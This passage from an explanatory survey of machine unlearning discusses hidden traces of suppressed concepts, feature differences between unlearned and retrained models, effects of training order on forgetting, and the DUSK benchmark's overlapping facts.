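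They also tried replacing the output with the absolute value of the score, which makes a hidden negative score visible. Suppose q = 1, b = −2 and m = 1. An input with only B has a score of −1 and now produces an output of 1, while an input with only A has a score of −3 and produces 3. The network seems to detect B again, but its output is larger when only A is present. AUROC with this change was 0.159, far worse than guessing. An auditor who tested only inputs containing B would have concluded that B had been recovered, so restoration tests also need inputs without the concept.

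When the compressing half could also change during suppression, restoring the bias no longer worked (AUROC 0.501) and a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so neither check detected B. A more flexible predictor made of decision trees still did, with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a small amount of noise to the features reduced this to 0.502, so the remaining trace was faint.

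The loss on B's own output was not needed for this weakening. In another test, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs. When B appeared in the inputs, the length of its contribution to the compressed features fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in every input, the length did not change. B occurred independently of the other features, so its contribution only disturbed their reconstruction. If v is B's contribution, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to v, the loss on those outputs is

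$$L(v)=L(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\top}Hv,$$

provided that the rest of the network stays fixed. Any part of v that affects the other outputs increases this loss, so training shrinks it.

A retain set might have a similar effect in a language model if its texts mention the target but their correct continuations don't depend on it. But knowledge about real subjects is seldom independent of everything else, and Samanta and colleagues say they haven't shown that language models behave this way.

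### Equal answers from different features

To check data deletion, researchers usually use a retrained model as the reference and mostly compare its answers with the unlearned model's. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows why equal answers may not be enough. For example, two models might each multiply one feature by one weight. If, for the same input, the retrained model has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, and the unlearned model has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, both answer 2.

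Suppose we now train only the weights on this input for one small step that should raise the answer. The change in a weight is proportional to the feature, so the change in the answer is proportional to the feature squared. If the step raises the retrained model's answer from 2 to 2.1, it raises the unlearned model's from 2 to 2.4, so the models no longer agree.

Dolgova and colleagues prove the general version for two models that agree on N inputs. Take one step of size η on example i, changing only the last layer, and let $F^{+}_{i}$ be the resulting predictions on all N inputs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the inputs. Then

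$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F^{+}_{\text{retr},i}-F^{+}_{\text{unl},i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\big\lVert\Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^{\top}-\Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^{\top}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Each entry of ΦΦᵀ is the product of the features of two inputs and measures how strongly training on one affects the answer to the other. The models keep agreeing after every such step only if each entry is the same for both models. In the example above, ΦΦᵀ is 1 for one model and 4 for the other, and both sides of the equation are 9.

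This matters if a company keeps training the model after unlearning, because two models that appear equally free of the concept in an audit can behave differently after the next update.

### When retraining learns a new feature

Unlearning may have to add something to a model to make it match a retrained one. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case with two ways to predict a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The first is a shortcut s, which always equals cy for some positive constant c. The second is an *XOR* feature, the product of two numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ that are each +1 or −1. The product is +1 if the numbers match and −1 if they don't, so neither number predicts the label on its own.

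| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut | XOR feature | Scale of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep | 1 − ε | right | right | √ε |
| To delete | ε | right | always wrong | √(1 − ε) |

The group to delete is small, but its numbers are larger. Multiplying two scaled numbers gives a signal of size ε in the large group and 1 − ε in the small one. Averaged over all the data, the XOR feature's evidence for the right label is

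$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon-\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)=0.$$

The two groups cancel exactly, so a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the small group, the XOR feature is always right, so the retrained model learns it. As training continues, the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison.

The XOR feature overtakes the shortcut because its contribution to the score for the right label eventually grows exponentially, while the shortcut's grows linearly. According to the paper's training equations, after an accumulated training signal of τ, the shortcut has added c²τ to that score and the XOR feature has added εδ² sinh(2ετ), where δ is the starting size of the XOR feature's weights.

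The theorem holds for any ε below one half, so in the limit of unlimited training, even a tiny deletion can change which feature dominates. But for a 1% deletion with c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the XOR feature catches up only at τ ≈ 830. Because the training signal shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident, reaching that point would take more than e⁸⁰⁰ units of training time. The construction proves that a deletion can require a new feature, but not that small deletions often do so in practice.

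Common unlearning methods don't easily reproduce the switch. Training on random labels for the deleted group leads to a ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength of (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 for a 1% deletion. With retraining, the ratio approaches zero. Further training on the retained data does not change the random-label limit. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it takes almost as long as retraining if the shortcut is strong enough or the starting weights are small enough.

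### Eight methods compared with retraining

To see whether real networks show such differences, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and removed one class from each of the 20 superclasses, a fifth of the data. They then compared groups of 20 models, each trained or unlearned with a different random seed. In each group, they looked for patterns in how features respond across many images and treated similar patterns in different models as one feature.

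Their main measure is the share of the retrained models' features that is missing from the unlearned ones. For each retrained feature t, let $w_t$ be its strength, $\rho_t$ its highest correlation with any feature in the unlearned models and γ the correlation that counts as a full match. The discrepancy is

$$D=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}},\qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho_t}{\gamma}\right)^{2}} .$$

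If there were two retrained features with strengths 3 and 1 and only the weaker one were missing, D would be about 0.32.

The researchers then froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives D on the flower images and the resulting accuracy.

| Model or method | Missing retrained features (D) | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
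| Original, no unlearning | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Accuracy was generally lower when more retrained features were missing, though NegGrad+ was the clearest exception. Most of these methods do well on standard unlearning tests, so those tests did not detect that the features had become up to 15 points less useful for a new task.

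The flower test measures collateral damage rather than forgetting, so the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored almost as well as the retrained one. Influence unlearning scored the same as the original because it had hardly changed the model's features. Dolgova and colleagues also examined the images to be forgotten, counting features that the unlearned models had and the retrained ones lacked. By that measure, influence unlearning stayed close to the original model, other methods moved far from it in the wrong direction, and none came close to retraining.

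They also trained a new last layer on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones, then tested it on all the forgotten images. The further a method's features were from the retrained model's, the more its accuracy tended to differ from that model's, in either direction. Models that had kept the original features formed a separate group, which fits the idea that those features make the forgotten classes easy to relearn.

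A correlation doesn't show that the missing features caused the losses, so the researchers changed the features directly. Giving a SalUn model the missing retrained features closed most of its gap on the new tasks, while giving it random features did not. On the relearning test, removing the surplus features and adding random ones also helped, though less than the right features did, so part of the improvement came from the removal.

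Comparing features in this way shows whether models that give the same answers also have the same features. But it requires many retrained models, and nobody is likely to train that many large language models. *RESTOR* points out that practitioners usually don't have even one model that has never seen the data, and that if they do, it is unclear how they should compare it with the unlearned model.

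### The order of training

The result of unlearning can also depend on the order in which the model learned its data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and every model then unlearned them by the same method. The paper uses refusals to study the effect of order, not because they should be removed.

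In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in training, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals came first and by 2.9 if they came last. Side effects also varied with the training order. For the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

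Yu and colleagues examined the removed concept more directly in a smaller experiment. They trained a Llama 3.2 3B model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. The model learned these three kinds of response in one of six orders, and the researchers then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became unlikely with two of the orders, but not with the remaining four. The same forget set and algorithm thus removed something like "complying with this request" from some models and "complying in these words" from others. Wu and colleagues found that unlearning also depends on how many wordings of a fact the model originally learned.

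Yu and colleagues explain the divergence with a linear model. Let Δθ₀ be the difference between the parameters of two models that learned the same data in different orders. If both models undergo t steps of gradient ascent on k forget examples with inputs X and step size η, the difference becomes

$$\Delta\theta_t=\Big(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\,\Delta\theta_0 .$$

Every step multiplies the difference between the two models by a number greater than one in the directions that the forget examples use. If that number is 1.1, the difference is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

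This argument assumes a single retrained model as the target. Each model could instead have its own reference, retrained in that model's original order, but an outside auditor often doesn't know that order. The result also covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. A retain set can make the models more similar again, although Yu and colleagues don't test how well this works.

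Audit results for one model don't carry over to another, even if both were trained on the same data and put through the same unlearning method. If a company fine-tunes its model further before unlearning, the unlearning may remove a different concept, so the company would have to repeat the tests.

### What a retrained model still knows

An exact match with a model retrained without the forget set shows that the influence of that data was removed, but not that the intended concept was, because the retrained model may have learned the concept from other documents.

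The benchmark *DUSK* (2025) makes this overlap explicit with sets of documents that describe facts in different styles. Some facts appear in every set and others in only one. If one set is the forget set, the ideal model loses the facts found only there and keeps the shared ones, because a retrained model can still learn those from the retain set (*DUSK*, 2026). Most of the nine methods tested could remove the surface text of the forget set, but they often failed to remove its unique facts without damaging knowledge of the shared ones.

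Suppose 100 documents in the training data give Harry Potter's birthday and the curator has found 60 of them. A model retrained without those 60 will probably still know the date from the other 40. If an audit uses the retrained model as its reference, an unlearned model that gives the date matches it, and one that doesn't counts as having forgotten too much. That result is right if the requester wanted the 60 documents deleted, but wrong if they wanted the model to know nothing about Harry Potter.
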